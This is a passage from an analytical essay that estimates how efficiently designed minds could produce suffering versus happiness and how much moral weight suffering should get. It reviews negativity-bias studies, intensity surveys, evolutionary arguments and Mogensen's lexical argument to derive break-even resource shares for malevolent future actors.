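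A benign civilisation might still fail to invent hedonium, and so gain nothing from a high H. This possibility belongs in the benign use efficiency, u_b. Also raising D/H because hedonium is hard to design would count the same problem twice.

### Total output and peak intensity

Knutsson points out that H and D could be equal even if pain can become far more intense than pleasure can, because H and D measure totals. Defenders of H = D can accept this, but then they can't treat evidence about the strongest possible feelings as direct evidence about D/H.

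How much the peaks matter depends on how energy use rises with intensity. As an illustration, let a mind use a fixed amount of energy F per second to run at all, plus c × x² to feel something at intensity x. Its yield is then:

x/(F + c × x²)

The yield per joule is greatest at intensity x = √(F/c), where it equals 1/(2√(F × c)). Beyond that intensity, a designer gets more out of each joule by building another mind than by intensifying the feelings of the first. The highest possible intensity therefore doesn't affect the maximum yield, as long as minds can reach √(F/c). If c is four times as large for pleasure as for pain and F is the same, D/H is only 2.

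The answer changes if making an experience more intense takes no extra energy. A designer would then push every mind to its limit, and if the limit for pain were ten times the limit for pleasure, D/H would be 10. So someone who believes that the worst agony far exceeds the greatest bliss can't infer D/H from that alone.

### Views on which pleasure has a ceiling

Hedonium is impossible on some theories. Some Epicurean views, for example, hold that the complete absence of pain is the limit of pleasure. The best possible experience would then be an untroubled one, equivalent to the reward program whose neutral point is 1. H would be zero, so any amount of dolorium would make the future net negative.

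An essay from the Center for Reducing Suffering defends a position close to this, suggesting that people may pursue food, sex and success to relieve cravings and needs, and not to reach a state that is good in itself. It cites Roger Thisdell, a meditator who has experienced many kinds of unusually intense bliss but still denies that pleasure is a positive. His testimony is relevant because most people who argue about extreme pleasure have never experienced anything close to it. But it concerns human brains, and it depends on how he interprets his experience. Moen's example of a pleasant surprise also challenges the idea that pleasure only relieves desires, since a person can enjoy something before having had time to want it.

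How good pleasure can get is a separate question from the moral one of whether it can compensate for pain. If the best experiences are only neutral, H is zero. If they are positive but can't make up for suffering, H is still above zero and the disagreement is about w.

The Center for Reducing Suffering also argues that future competition might favour beings driven by disproportionately intense suffering, as past competition seems to have done. That would increase incidental suffering but wouldn't change D/H, because hedonium and dolorium have no tasks to perform and so don't need motivation.

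### Friendship, knowledge and autonomy

Many people value a mixture of meaning, friendship, love and beauty rather than pleasure alone, but Chi observes that they often still regard extreme pain as simple and extremely bad. If these complex goods take more computation than extreme pain does, a joule of energy produces less value than disvalue. Anthis (2022), in *The Future Might Not Be So Great*, calls this the "complexity asymmetry" and relates it to the Anna Karenina principle, which says that success requires avoiding several faults, any one of which can cause failure. Anthis has never heard anyone argue that value is simpler than disvalue.

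In a comment on Chi's post, calebp objected that the good things on the list have equally complex opposites, such as hostility for friendship and hate for love. He saw no reason why a program simulating two robots as friends should be much longer than one simulating them as enemies. Michael St. Jules replied that complex evils exist but a malevolent holder doesn't need them. Almost everyone agrees that extreme suffering can be extremely bad, but far fewer agree on any equally simple good. For example, many people would discount the joy of someone who falsely believes that a partner loves him, but few would discount agony because it was based on a false belief.

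St. Jules answers calebp's objection but doesn't show that complex goods use much more energy. Chi infers energy efficiency directly from computational complexity, but a program's length doesn't determine how much energy it uses, since a short program can run for a trillion steps. A mind capable of friendship might need a long description and still run on little power.

Lukas Gloor, another commenter, gave a more concrete reason to expect a difference in energy. Many people want relationships with real minds that have their own memories, not with characters a simulation invents to please them. A world that provides this can't pack sentient minds too tightly. A dystopia can be repetitive, solitary and without freedom, which may even make it worse. Gloor doesn't estimate the difference. The other minds in a genuine relationship can also have good lives, so the energy they use can support happiness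 too.

On a purely hedonistic view, both sides can use matter designed only for feeling. But if only a whole mind can have a good life, while a stripped-down one can still suffer fully, only the malevolent side can use such matter. Its advantage might then be as large as the gap Shulman expects between hedonium and computing matter built for other purposes, which is orders of magnitude, so the ratio could be 100 or 1,000. The value of a whole life partly offsets this, because the comparison depends on value produced per joule rather than energy used per mind, and someone who prizes friendship and knowledge may think a rich life contains far more good than the pleasure in it.

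In the formula, H would then be the most value of any kind that a joule can produce, and u_b would be the fraction of that value benign holders achieve. An estimate that raises D/H to 1,000 because good lives need whole minds, and also sets u_b to 0.001 because benign holders build whole minds instead of hedonium, counts the same energy requirement twice.

### The range of D/H

The table gives a rough range for each view and the break-even share if the two sides together hold all resources and all other inputs are equal. The first and last rows follow from their assumptions, while the others are judgements about how much the arguments could change the ratio.

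| View | D/H | Break-even share |
|---|---|---|
| Only pleasure and pain matter, and every mind has a mirror image | 1 | 50% |
| Only pleasure and pain matter, but pleasure needs more upkeep or has a lower limit | 2 to 10 | 33% to 9.1% |
| Good lives need whole minds or a real world that goes well, but suffering does not | 10 to 1,000 | 9.1% to 0.1% |
| No experience is better than an untroubled one | No finite value | 0% |

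Ratios below 1 are also possible. For example, if intense suffering requires both an unpleasant state and a frustrated attempt to escape it, while bliss requires only a pleasant state, suffering would need more machinery. No one has tested whether suffering needs both parts, so a hedonist should allow for ratios below 1, perhaps down to 0.3, where the break-even share is 77%. For a hedonist who accepts that pleasure can be positive, a reasonable range is about 0.3 to 10, with a middle estimate at or slightly above 1. A ratio of 100 or more requires a richer theory of what makes a life good, or evidence that pleasure in designed minds faces a limit that pain does not.

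## What human and animal evidence says about the most intense pleasure and pain

We have no direct evidence of how hedonium or dolorium would feel, so people who believe that suffering can be more intense than happiness usually argue from humans and other animals. A minute of torture seems worse than a minute of any familiar pleasure seems good, and if the same were true of designed minds, D/H might be well above 1. Researchers know a fair amount about how bad events affect people and how brains process pain and pleasure, but few of their measurements put the most intense pain and the most intense pleasure on one scale.

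### Negativity bias

Psychologists call the greater influence of bad things "negativity bias". *Bad Is Stronger Than Good* (Baumeister, Bratslavsky and colleagues, 2001) reviewed research on emotions, relationships, learning and first impressions, and found hardly any cases in which good had the greater effect. In one study it cites, Brickman and colleagues interviewed lottery winners and people paralysed in accidents about a year after the event. The winners were no happier than a comparison group, while the accident victims were significantly less happy.

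Baumeister and colleagues concede that no one can show that a lottery win and a paralysing accident are events of equal size. Comparing equal sums of money is fairer. In thought experiments by Kahneman and Tversky, people said that losing a sum would distress them more than gaining the same sum would please them. Diary studies also help, because they cover all the events of a day. Sheldon and colleagues found that people tended to feel worse the day after a bad day, but a good day had no noticeable effect on the next one.

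The results of a diary study by David and colleagues were more mixed. Bad events affected bad moods about as much as good events affected good moods. But bad events also reduced good moods, while good events did not reduce bad ones.

In these findings, Baumeister and colleagues count bad as stronger than good if its effects are larger, more consistent, more varied or longer-lasting. Their most striking example is trauma, a single event that can damage health, mood and behaviour for years, and they know of no positive event with comparable effects. We can learn a lot from this about what follows an extreme experience, but not how intense the experience was while it lasted, because an insult that hurt only slightly can occupy someone for weeks and a superb meal can be forgotten by morning.

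The review also has weaknesses as evidence. The topic was too broad for a systematic search, so the reviewers started from roughly 100 replies to an email to members of a psychological society, and they gave more weight to agreement between research areas than to the quality of the studies in each. Corns (2018), in *Rethinking the Negativity Bias*, argues that psychologists should reject the general principle. Baumeister defended it in an interview with the British Psychological Society, *Life is mostly good, despite the greater power of bad things*. He said that a general rule in psychology assumes all else is equal, and that neither he nor other researchers who looked had found a genuine exception.

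Bad events may affect people more than good ones partly because they are rarer. In-Mind, a psychology magazine, describes an experiment on how people come to like or dislike something based on the images shown with it. Negative images had more influence than positive ones only when they were rare, and a single positive image in one group had more influence than four positive images in another. The magazine concludes that evolution can't fully explain negativity bias. If rarity accounts for much of the bias in daily life, then the bias is partly about attention and is a poor guide to how intense pain and pleasure can get.

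### How widely feelings vary in strength

Gómez-Emilsson and Percy (2023) propose in *The heavy-tailed valence hypothesis* that the most intense human pleasures and pains are at least 100 times as intense as the mildest and happen often enough to matter for policy. A scale from 0 to 10, taken literally, allows a factor of only about ten.

Their evidence comes from a survey that Gómez-Emilsson ran in 2019 on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks. *Logarithmic Scales of Pleasure and Pain* (Gómez-Emilsson, 2019) had already reported the same data, so the two publications count as one piece of evidence. The survey received 110 responses, and Gómez-Emilsson discarded 13 that seemed to come from bots. The remaining 97 respondents named their three most pleasurable and three most painful experiences, rated them from 0 to 10, and estimated how many times more intense the top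 experience was than the second.

The median answer was 2 for both pleasure and pain, so half of the respondents rated their most intense experience as at least twice as intense as their second (the 2023 abstract gives "over half"). For pain, a quarter rated it as at least four times as intense.

Gómez-Emilsson and Percy reason that about six steps of this size would take a person from the mildest experience to one 100 times as intense. Six doublings give a factor of 64, so it takes nearly seven, but the bigger problem is that they assume the lower steps are as large as the top one. Suppose the chance that an experience exceeds an intensity x is proportional to 1/x. Then half of the time, a person's most intense experience will be at least twice as intense as the second most intense, and a quarter of the time it will be at least four times as intense, which fits the answers about pain. But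 the median ratio is only about 1.4 between the second and third, and about 1.3 between the third and fourth. On this curve, covering a factor of 100 typically takes more than fifty experiences. Most adults have had more than that, so the hypothesis may still be right, but the top ratio supports it less directly than the six-step argument implies.

The 2023 paper also compared the answers with two simulated populations. In one, the intensity of experiences followed a normal distribution, where extreme values are very rare. In the other, it followed a lognormal distribution, which has a longer tail of extreme values. The lognormal simulation matched the answers better. But the comparison rescaled each set of ratios to run from 0 to 1, so it tested the shape of the curve but not the size of the ratios.

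People may also use numbers loosely. Someone who rates two pains at 10 and 8 implies a ratio of 1.25, but may still say that the first was twice as bad. In the usable answers, 86% of people gave a higher ratio for pain than their own ratings implied, and 88% did so for pleasure. Gómez-Emilsson and Percy suspect that the scale has a "kink", because people use most of it for ordinary feelings and have to squeeze a huge range of extreme ones between about 8 and 10. Another explanation is that people say "twice as bad" when they only mean "clearly worse". The researchers list exaggeration and poor numeracy among their concerns and suggest extra questions to check for both.

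The equal medians show at most that the top experience stands out from the second by a similar factor for pleasure and for pain. They don't show that pleasure and pain are symmetric, because the ratios would be the same even if every pain were ten times as intense as the corresponding pleasure. In Gómez-Emilsson's report, a mother's death averaged 9.4 for pain and the birth of a child 9.2 for pleasure, but one scale ended at the highest possible pain and the other at the highest possible pleasure. The ratings don't show whether those two end points are equally far from zero. The respondents' experiences fell into 124 categories of pain and only 77 of pleasure, which suggests that there are more ways to suffer, but doesn't show that any of them is more intense.

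The sample was small, and the 2023 paper seems to misdescribe it. The paper treats respondents as highly educated because they had a "master's qualification". The 2019 report explains that "Masters" is a status Mechanical Turk gives to workers with a good record, and that Gómez-Emilsson required it for 90 of the 110 responses.

Some pain scales also imply a wide range. Justin Schmidt, an entomologist, let more than 80 species of insect sting him and rated the pain from 1 to 4. He says that each point is about ten times as painful as the one before, so a 4 would be about 1,000 times as painful as a 1. People with cluster headaches, which are among the most painful conditions known, use a scale on which a 10 is ten times as intense as a 5. If every point multiplies the pain by the same factor, a 10 is about 63 times as intense as a 1. Both scales are rules of thumb from people with unusual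 experience of pain, and their ranges differ by more than a factor of ten.

Reports of extreme pleasure are harder to find, perhaps because few people have felt it. Gómez-Emilsson collects descriptions of bliss from deep meditation and from certain epileptic seizures. Four of his 97 respondents also named the drug MDMA among their three best experiences. Surveys he cites suggest that around 12% of people have tried it, which would be about twelve of the respondents, so about a third of those who had tried it put it in their top three. People can apparently feel pleasures that ordinary life seldom provides, so comparing torture with a good dinner understates how intense pleasure can be.

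### What self-reports can measure

A person's reports are most useful for comparing that person's own feelings of the same kind. If a woman who has had both a broken arm and a kidney stone says the stone was far worse, we have little reason to doubt her. Comparisons between people are weaker, because one person's 10 may be as intense as another's 7. According to *The Measurement of Pleasure and Pain*, an article in *Perspectives on Psychological Science*, older methods of scaling sensations do not give valid comparisons of pleasure and pain across individuals or groups.

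Comparing pain with pleasure within one person avoids that difficulty but has others. People tend to forget bad experiences faster than good ones, and Tomasik finds that he can't recall how awful his own worst suffering felt. Surveys may also miss the people who have come closest to either extreme. Gómez-Emilsson and Percy hope that none of their respondents had been tortured, so they expect their method to underestimate the full range.

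Counting the steps that a person can just notice seems more objective, and the 2023 paper uses such a count in a thought experiment to argue that a wide range of feeling would be a real fact about a mind, not an arbitrary choice of units. But it isn't clear how much each step changes the feeling. For weight, brightness and many other stimuli, people notice a change only when it exceeds a certain percentage, which is known as Weber's law. Perhaps the senses compress the stimulus, so that each noticeable step adds the same amount of feeling. Gómez-Emilsson thinks that for pleasure and pain the law applies to the feeling itself, so each step increases it by a certain percentage. A hundred equal steps would make a feeling 100 times as strong as one step, while a hundred steps of 10% each would multiply it by almost 14,000. So two people who agree on every report could disagree by a factor of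 more than 100 about the range of human pain.

### Trading pain against pleasure

We can compare extreme pleasure and pain by asking how much of one people would accept in exchange for the other. If someone would endure a minute of some pain for ten minutes of some pleasure, but not for nine, the pain counts about ten times as much per minute in that person's decision. Tomasik thinks that, for most of us, no single emotional event would be worth an equal number of minutes of torture. That is probably true, and it is the most direct reason to believe that human pain can be more intense than human pleasure. It implies that the ratio of pain to pleasure is above 1, but not how far above, and it may reflect both a difference in intensity and a conviction that suffering matters more.

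Health economists measure how much people value health by asking what they would give up for it. In a time trade-off, people say how many years of life they would give up to live the rest in full health. In a standard gamble, they say what risk of death they would accept for a cure. Gómez-Emilsson and Percy suggest adapting these methods to happiness, such as by asking how many fairly pleasant days someone would exchange for bland ones to get one more day as good as the best they can imagine. The answers would show how much more pleasure the best days contain than a rating scale suggests. To compare the most intense pleasure with the most intense pain, a survey would have to include both in the same trade.

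The answers also depend on when someone gives them. A prisoner under torture may be willing to sacrifice all future happiness to make it stop. Tomasik points out that a pleasure could be so intense that a person would, in the moment, accept endless suffering to prolong it. Dostoevsky, who had ecstatic seizures, has a character in *The Idiot* say that one would gladly give ten years of life for a few seconds of such bliss. Taken literally, if the bliss lasts five seconds, each second is worth more than 60 million seconds of ordinary life. Few people would use that number in a calculation, but anyone who rejects it as a measurement needs a reason to accept the prisoner's trade-off as one.

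Choices made in calmer moments are also imperfect evidence. Tomasik observes that people who inject drugs with needles that may carry HIV are not getting more pleasure than the suffering they risk. Animals make trade-offs too, and researchers can observe them without relying on words. Mice in pain eat less of a food they like, and morphine restores their appetite. But such experiments show what an animal is motivated to do, which can differ from what it feels. Raising dopamine, a chemical messenger in the brain, makes animals work harder for tasty food without increasing the signs that they enjoy it.

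### Shared regions and separate cells

Brain scans show activity in many of the same regions during pain and pleasure, including the amygdala, the orbitofrontal cortex and the nucleus accumbens, a structure deep in the forebrain. At a finer scale, pain and pleasure involve different areas or cells. In rodents, the front of the accumbens's outer shell is involved in pleasure, while stimulating areas further back makes the animals react as if things had become more unpleasant. In monkeys, some cells in the amygdala respond to good outcomes and neighbouring cells respond to bad ones.

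The chemistry of pleasure and pain overlaps in a similar way. Opioids that act on the brain's mu receptors, such as morphine, make sweet tastes more pleasant and make pain and bitter tastes less unpleasant. Drugs that block these receptors reduce enjoyment of food. But opioids that act on kappa receptors relieve pain while producing an unpleasant state, so pain relief and pleasure can't be the same process.

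Pain and pleasure also suppress each other. Food and sex reduce pain in rats, and athletes sometimes don't notice an injury until the match is over. One explanation is that the brain turns down whichever signal matters less for survival at that moment. This requires comparing good and bad on a common scale, which fits Moen's view that pleasure and pain lie on one dimension. But a common scale doesn't imply that pleasure and pain have equal ranges. Separate groups of cells handle them in several brain regions, so evolution could have extended one range without extending the other.

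Brain scans can't settle whether pain or pleasure has the greater range of intensity, because most of them measure blood flow or the release of a chemical, and no one knows how much feeling a given change represents. Gómez-Emilsson and Percy cite recordings from macaques in which the sizes of bursts of brain activity had a long tail of very large values. If intense feelings corresponded to such bursts, extreme experiences would be more common than a normal distribution implies. The recordings don't show that they correspond, and even if they did, they wouldn't be evidence that pain has a greater range than pleasure.

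### Why evolution might have made pain stronger

The usual explanation for strong pain compares what an animal can lose at one moment with what it can gain. A young animal that can expect ten more surviving offspring loses all ten if it is fatally injured. A mating with a one in five chance of producing one surviving offspring adds an average of 0.2 offspring. Avoiding the injury therefore matters fifty times as much as securing the mating, and an animal that felt the two equally would take too many risks. Baumeister and colleagues similarly argue that ignoring danger even once may leave a person maimed or dead, whereas they may merely regret ignoring an opportunity.

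Gains can occasionally be large as well. A man who won great power might have had far more children than an average man, so winning was worth more than survival. Magnus Vinding raises this possibility in the Center for Reducing Suffering's reply to the evolutionary argument, but he doesn't think it removes the asymmetry. Having many children requires many matings, each a small gain, whereas a single event can cause death. A powerful man would also lose more by dying than anyone else would.

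But the intensity of a feeling need not be proportional to what is at stake for fitness. Pain only needs to be strong enough to override whatever else the animal wants at the time, and extra intensity brings no benefit. If more intense feelings take more energy, evolution should have kept them no stronger than necessary. Gómez-Emilsson and Percy answer that a brain may need spare capacity for the rare occasions when many reasons for distress or joy coincide. So we can use the fifty-to-one ratio in the example to infer which way the asymmetry probably runs, but not to estimate how much more intense pain is.

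Some of the worst pains also fit the account badly. Nine of the 97 survey respondents listed a kidney stone among their worst pains and nine listed a migraine, but our ancestors could do little about either. The intensity of these pains is more plausibly a by-product of a system that evolved for other threats. If the account is right, the gap between pain and pleasure should vary between species. Pacific salmon breed once and then die, so a salmon at the spawning ground has as much to gain from breeding as to lose from an injury. If salmon feel anything, the account gives no reason to expect their pains to exceed their pleasures by as much as ours do.

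### What follows for minds that did not evolve

Shulman sets this asymmetry aside because a designer need not copy it. The greater strength of human pain would then be an accident of our history and have no bearing on D/H.

Vinding mostly grants that losses mattered more than gains to our ancestors. He questions the further claim that evolution used pleasure as a positive reward for gains, as it used pain to penalize losses. If we seek relief from cravings and needs both when we pursue gains and when we avoid losses, or if the Epicurean view of pleasure is right, a designer who removed evolution's constraints could make a mind completely content, but there would be no greater pleasure to intensify.

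The biological evidence is mixed on the Epicurean view that pleasure is only the absence of pain. Food tastes better to people who are hungry, as a need-based account predicts. Kappa opioids are harder for the view to explain, since they relieve pain but leave the animal feeling bad. A defender can say that the drug replaces one disturbance with another. This reply is consistent, but if every state short of bliss must contain some hidden disturbance, it is hard to see what experiment could count against the view.

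Vinding also argues that we can already compare strong pleasures with mild pains. He quotes writers who find that happiness has less moral priority than suffering even when the happiness is clearly more intense, and he reports the same from his own introspection. If they are right, a skew in intensity can't explain their judgement. Someone on Shulman's side could answer that evolution may have shaped how we value feelings as well as how intense they are. It is also unclear how these writers know that the pleasure was more intense, since surveys have trouble putting pleasure and pain on one scale.

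Our limited experience of extreme pleasure and pain is a reason to widen the range of estimates of how they compare, but not to centre that range on symmetry. Defenders of symmetry often argue that no one has felt the greatest possible pleasure, so we should be modest about what it could outweigh. Vinding replies that hardly anyone has felt the worst possible suffering either. If an untroubled state is the best there is, many people have come close to the best possible experience and very few to the worst, so more experience of the extremes would make us more pessimistic.

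Evolution may also have biased us in favour of life. Vinding cites the philosopher Thomas Metzinger's view that people have an "existence bias" and will do almost anything to go on living. This weakens the argument that people who continue through long periods of misery must expect later happiness to make up for it, since they may simply be unable to want to stop. Two further biases Vinding suggests are more speculative. We are so used to positive and negative numbers that we may assign them to feelings without asking whether they fit, and we may credit things that relieve suffering with a positive value of their own.

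Tomasik thinks that the worst pains of evolved creatures are more intense than their greatest pleasures, but that this is probably a result of evolution rather than a feature of minds in general. He cites the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, who listed the functions of pleasure and pain and found them much alike: both narrow attention, displace other goals and teach the animal what to do next time. Tomasik also holds that no amount of happiness can cancel extreme torture. He argues that this is because preventing extreme suffering has moral priority even over equally strong happiness, rather than because extreme suffering is by nature stronger than extreme happiness.

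His position shows that someone can give up the human asymmetry as evidence about D/H and still expect a small malevolent share to make the future net negative, because of the moral weight w. He admits that his focus on suffering probably comes from the same evolved bias. Had he grown up where five seconds of the best pleasure outweighed a lifetime's pain, he might have put pleasure first. He doesn't see this as a reason to change his mind, since every value has some causal history. A reader who thinks moral judgements can be mistaken has more reason to worry about where this one came from.

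### From peak intensity to yield per joule

Even a perfect measurement of the most intense human pleasure and pain would not give D/H, because H and D are totals per joule. Neither surveys nor scans show how much feeling a given amount of energy produces.

The human evidence applies more directly if the holders of cosmic resources run faithful copies of human brains. Suppose both sides do so on the same hardware, a copy uses the same power whatever it feels, and pain and pleasure of equal size have equal weight. If peak pain is ten times as large as peak pleasure, r is 10 and the break-even share is 9.1%. Duration can matter just as much. About a year after the event, the lottery winners were no happier than the comparison group, while the accident victims were still less happy. If a copied brain could stay at its worst for half the time but at its best for only a tenth, r would be 50 and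 the break-even share about 2%.

These numbers belong in the use efficiencies, because they measure what two groups of holders get out of a kind of mind that neither has optimised. They apply only if benign holders leave the copies as evolution made them. A civilisation that could copy a human brain might be able to remove its boredom and its tendency to get used to good things, and each improvement would bring r closer to what the same hardware could achieve with minds designed for happiness.

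## How much moral weight suffering gets against happiness

Someone who thinks that a joule can yield as much pleasure as pain may still believe, as Tomasik does, that extreme pain matters more. If D equals H and both sides use their resources equally well, the harm ratio r equals the moral weight w, and the break-even share is 1/(1 + w).

### From equal weight to absolute priority

Traditional utilitarians give pleasure and pain equal weight, so w is 1 and malevolent holders need half of all resources to make the future net negative. Weak negative utilitarians count both but give suffering more weight. In a 2016 essay on such views, Knutsson applies the label both to people who care almost as much about happiness as about suffering and to people who care almost only about suffering, as well as everyone in between. A weak negative utilitarian's threshold is therefore below 50%, but it could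 be 40% or 0.01%.

Lexical views give suffering still more weight. The most discussed is lexical threshold negative utilitarianism, which holds that no amount of happiness can outweigh suffering beyond a certain point, but enough happiness can outweigh lesser suffering. The EA Forum's *Negative utilitarianism* places this view between the weak and strong forms. The strongest views give happiness no weight.

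| View | w | Break-even share |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weight | 1 | 50% |
| Finite extra weight | 3 | 25% |
| Finite extra weight | 10 | 9.1% |
| Finite extra weight | 100 | 0.99% |
| Lexical threshold view | No finite value | 0% if anyone suffers badly enough |
| Happiness has no weight | No finite value | 0% if anyone suffers at all |

A w of 100 is already a strong position. Someone who holds it would refuse to let a person suffer for one minute in return for 90 minutes of equally intense pleasure.

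The finite shares in the table assume that benign holders cause no suffering. If they cause one unit of suffering for every ten units of happiness, the suffering cancels out the happiness when w is 10, and the break-even share falls from 9.1% to zero. On a lexical view, one case of extreme suffering in a benign holder's laboratory makes the future net negative even if malevolent holders own nothing.

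The weight can also vary with intensity. Knutsson describes views on which each further unit of suffering in the same individual adds more disvalue than the one before. Someone might give a headache the same weight as an equally strong pleasure, but give each unit of agony a hundred times that weight. Malevolent holders who produce agony would then need only about 1% of resources to outweigh the benign majority, a threshold that would be hard to predict from the weight the person gives to headaches.

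### Mogensen's argument for a lexical view

In *The weight of suffering*, Mogensen (2022) derives a lexical view from assumptions that many people find plausible. Together they imply that some kind of tortured life is so bad that adding even one to the world makes things worse, no matter how many good lives come with it or how good they are. If this is right, a future with one such life and 20 billion galaxies of bliss is worse than an empty universe. Mogensen wants to find out what we have to give up to avoid this conclusion, and doesn't say we should accept it.

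Three of his assumptions concern how to rank populations:

- Completeness: for any two populations, at least one is at least as good as the other.
- Transitivity: if A is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.
- Separability: adding the same unaffected people to two populations doesn't change which is better.

He then adds two moral premises. The first is that some number of tortured lives is worse than any number of lives that are almost worth living. He takes the example from the philosopher Tim Mulgan, who imagined ten billion people living long lives of unbroken agony. The second is that enough lives not worth living can outweigh any group of good lives, even if each bad life is only slightly bad.

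The derivation has two steps. The first is to show that a single tortured life is worse than any number of slightly bad lives. Suppose instead that one tortured life were no worse than a million slightly bad ones. By separability and transitivity, two tortured lives would then be no worse than two million slightly bad ones, and ten billion would be no worse than ten million billion. This contradicts the first premise, and the same reasoning rules out any other number in place of a million.

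The second step starts with any number of blissful lives. By the second premise, adding them along with enough slightly bad lives would be worse than adding neither group. The first step implies that replacing all the slightly bad lives with one tortured life would be worse still, so the blissful lives can't make up for the tortured one.

### What a critic can reject

Mogensen can't take seriously giving up transitivity. People who judge a population by its average wellbeing give up separability, but on their view the value of creating new lives can depend on how well people live in places we can't affect. An average view also gives the same break-even share as a total view, because a population's average wellbeing is below zero exactly when its total is.

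He finds it more plausible to reject completeness, since two populations may not be equally good even though neither is better. Even without completeness, the argument still supports the weaker conclusion that some number of tortured lives, perhaps ten billion, outweighs any number of good ones. On Bostrom's cautious estimate, an average star could support about ten billion biological humans, so a malevolent holder might need only one star to create that many tortured lives.

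A critic who rejects the first premise would normally accept the Reverse Repugnant Conclusion, which says that a large enough number of lives just short of being worth living is worse than ten billion lives of agony. Many people find this hard to believe, but total utilitarians are committed to it, and it lets them keep w finite. Mogensen also considers rejecting both the premise and the Reverse Repugnant Conclusion, so that neither population is always worse. This doesn't help an optimist much, because a future with enough tortured lives would still not be as good as an empty one, however blissful everyone else was.

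The last option is to reject the second premise and hold that some lives are so good that they justify any number of slightly bad ones. Mogensen describes a theory, Lexical Total Utilitarianism, that has this result. It gives each life two scores, one for what is deep and important, such as autonomy or meaning, and one for more trivial goods and bads. The simplest version compares populations by their total deep scores and uses their total trivial scores only to break ties.

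This theory gives a finite break-even share, but the share depends on what benign holders create. Suppose a rich human life has a deep score of 5 and a tortured life has one of −10. Two rich lives then offset one tortured life, so if each life takes the same resources, r is 2 and the break-even share is 33%. If a mind made of hedonium feels constant pleasure but has a deep score of zero, no amount of hedonium can offset a single tortured life. Someone who uses this theory to avoid Mogensen's conclusion can't also rely on hedonium to outweigh dolorium.

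### Extinction, Omelas and the empty universe

Mogensen thinks the biggest drawback of accepting his conclusion is that it seems to make human extinction desirable, since some future lives will almost certainly be terrible. He suggests we could soften this by defining a tortured life as one so bad that it may never occur, and that we could also have reasons to preserve humanity that don't depend on the value of the resulting population.

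Setting a very high bar for how terrible a life has to be to count may work for a future without malevolent holders. It works much less well when a holder wants to cause as much suffering as possible and has the technology to design minds, because that holder has a motive to create lives terrible enough to meet any bar.

Vinding thinks the objection about extinction is weaker than Mogensen suggests. In the Center for Reducing Suffering's *Comments on Mogensen's "The weight of suffering"*, he points out that the conclusion only compares terrible lives with good ones. Someone can accept it and still believe that killing people or violating their rights is about as bad as creating a terrible life, which would count against a violent extinction. Humanity might also reduce suffering on balance, for example by ending it among wild animals. And Vinding doubts that extinction would be bad if it happened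 because everyone chose not to have children.

These replies are reasonable, but they bear more on what to do about humanity's survival than on whether the future's total value is positive or negative. On the lexical view, no amount of happiness can make the total positive in a future with enough torture, and counting killings and rights violations as additional harms can only make that future worse. The replies help only if an empty future would itself come about through killings or rights violations.

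Mogensen and Vinding also disagree about *The Ones Who Walk Away from Omelas*, Ursula K. Le Guin's story about a joyful city whose happiness depends on keeping one child in misery in a cellar. Many readers sympathise with the citizens who leave, which might suggest that these readers hold a lexical view. Mogensen thinks they are reacting to the city's wrongful use of the child. He imagines a different case, in which the child lives in a distant country and her suffering doesn't cause the city's happiness, but rescuing her would destroy the city. In that case, he no longer thinks the city's joy is too little to justify letting her suffer.

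Vinding replies that the child's suffering, though horrific, is far from the worst possible, so a lexical threshold could lie well beyond it. He also objects to the mention of destruction, because someone may think it bad to destroy a city without thinking that happy lives outweigh miserable ones. He would rather start with no one in existence and ask whether it would be good to create both the city and the child. This test suits the present question better because that question also compares a future with an empty one.

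### A paradise with one hell

Most people find it hard to believe that a single tortured life could make a universe of happy people worse than nothing. This objection to lexical views seems especially strong if the happy people did nothing wrong and couldn't have prevented the torture. It doesn't refute those views, but anyone who finds the implication incredible has a reason to reject one of Mogensen's premises.

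A related objection compares a huge population of blissful lives, each with one slight discomfort, with a small population in constant agony. If only suffering counts, and slight discomforts add up, the blissful population is worse once it is large enough. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Comparing repugnant conclusions* responds that a lexical view, on which no number of slight discomforts can be as bad as agony, avoids this result. Critics therefore need different objections for views that add up all suffering and views that give agony priority.

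The essay also offers a counterexample to views on which enough happiness can outweigh any suffering. In it, a vast population always feels pleasure at the maximum level of 100, except for one moment at 99. These views imply that creating some lives of pure agony would be good if it raised that moment to 100 for enough people. For example, if each life of agony has a value of −100 billion units, one such life would be worth creating to give slightly more than 100 billion people one extra unit each. A w of 100 would increase the required number of people to 10 trillion but wouldn't remove the implication. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Reply to Gustafsson* argues that allowing torture to create tiny pleasures is even harder to accept than allowing it to prevent tiny pains.

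Each side can therefore point to something repugnant in the other's view. Vinding adds in *Essays on Suffering-Focused Ethics* that people who think happiness can outweigh suffering rarely explain what it means for one person's pleasure to cancel out another's pain. A defender could answer that we make similar trades in our own lives, as when someone drives to a party despite a tiny risk of burning to death in a crash. Such choices are some evidence against a lexical view about one's own suffering, but weaker evidence about the suffering malevolent holders would cause, because their victims suffer for certain and get none of the benefits.

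### Slightly milder pains

Lexical views also have a problem with sequences of gradually milder pains. *Against negative utilitarianism*, an essay on the EA Forum, uses the example of someone scalded in boiling water. If the water were slightly cooler, the pain would be slightly milder, and enough small reductions would leave only a minor inconvenience. A lexical view implies that at some step in this sequence, no amount of the milder pain can outweigh the slightly more severe pain before it.

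Suppose that at each of 50 steps, a thousand people suffering the milder pain is worse than one person suffering the stronger pain. By transitivity, 10¹⁵⁰ people in slightly uncomfortable water is worse than one person in boiling water. To avoid this result, someone who accepts transitivity must claim that at one of the steps, where the temperature change is barely noticeable, no number of people in the cooler water is worse than one person in the hotter water. Mogensen's first premise faces the same difficulty, because it gives torture priority over any amount of mild misery.

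A defender could put the threshold at the point where the victim can no longer bear the pain and would give up anything to make it stop. This would explain why one step matters more than the others, although the point where pain becomes unbearable is probably vague too.

*Against negative utilitarianism* quotes another reply from Knutsson. On some lexical threshold views, each extra unit of happiness adds less value than the last. Suppose the total value of happiness can never exceed 1,000, and the disvalue of a burn rises smoothly from 1 to 2,000 as the water gets hotter. Then no amount of happiness can outweigh a burn with a disvalue above 1,000, yet the disvalue never jumps between neighbouring temperatures. But if small pains add up, no amount of happiness can outweigh 1,001 burns with a disvalue of 1 each either, so this version doesn't give torture any special status.

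### Surveys about happy and unhappy lives

Caviola, Althaus and colleagues (2022), in *Population ethical intuitions*, asked people in the United States to make trade-offs much like the 99-to-1 puzzle. In the first experiment, participants imagined a world of 1,000 people who were either extremely happy, with feelings like falling in love, or extremely unhappy, with feelings like being tortured. Some said what percentage of the people would have to be happy for it to be better that the world existed, and others said what percentage of the time everyone would have to be happy. Among the 474 participants who passed the check questions, both averages were about 75%.

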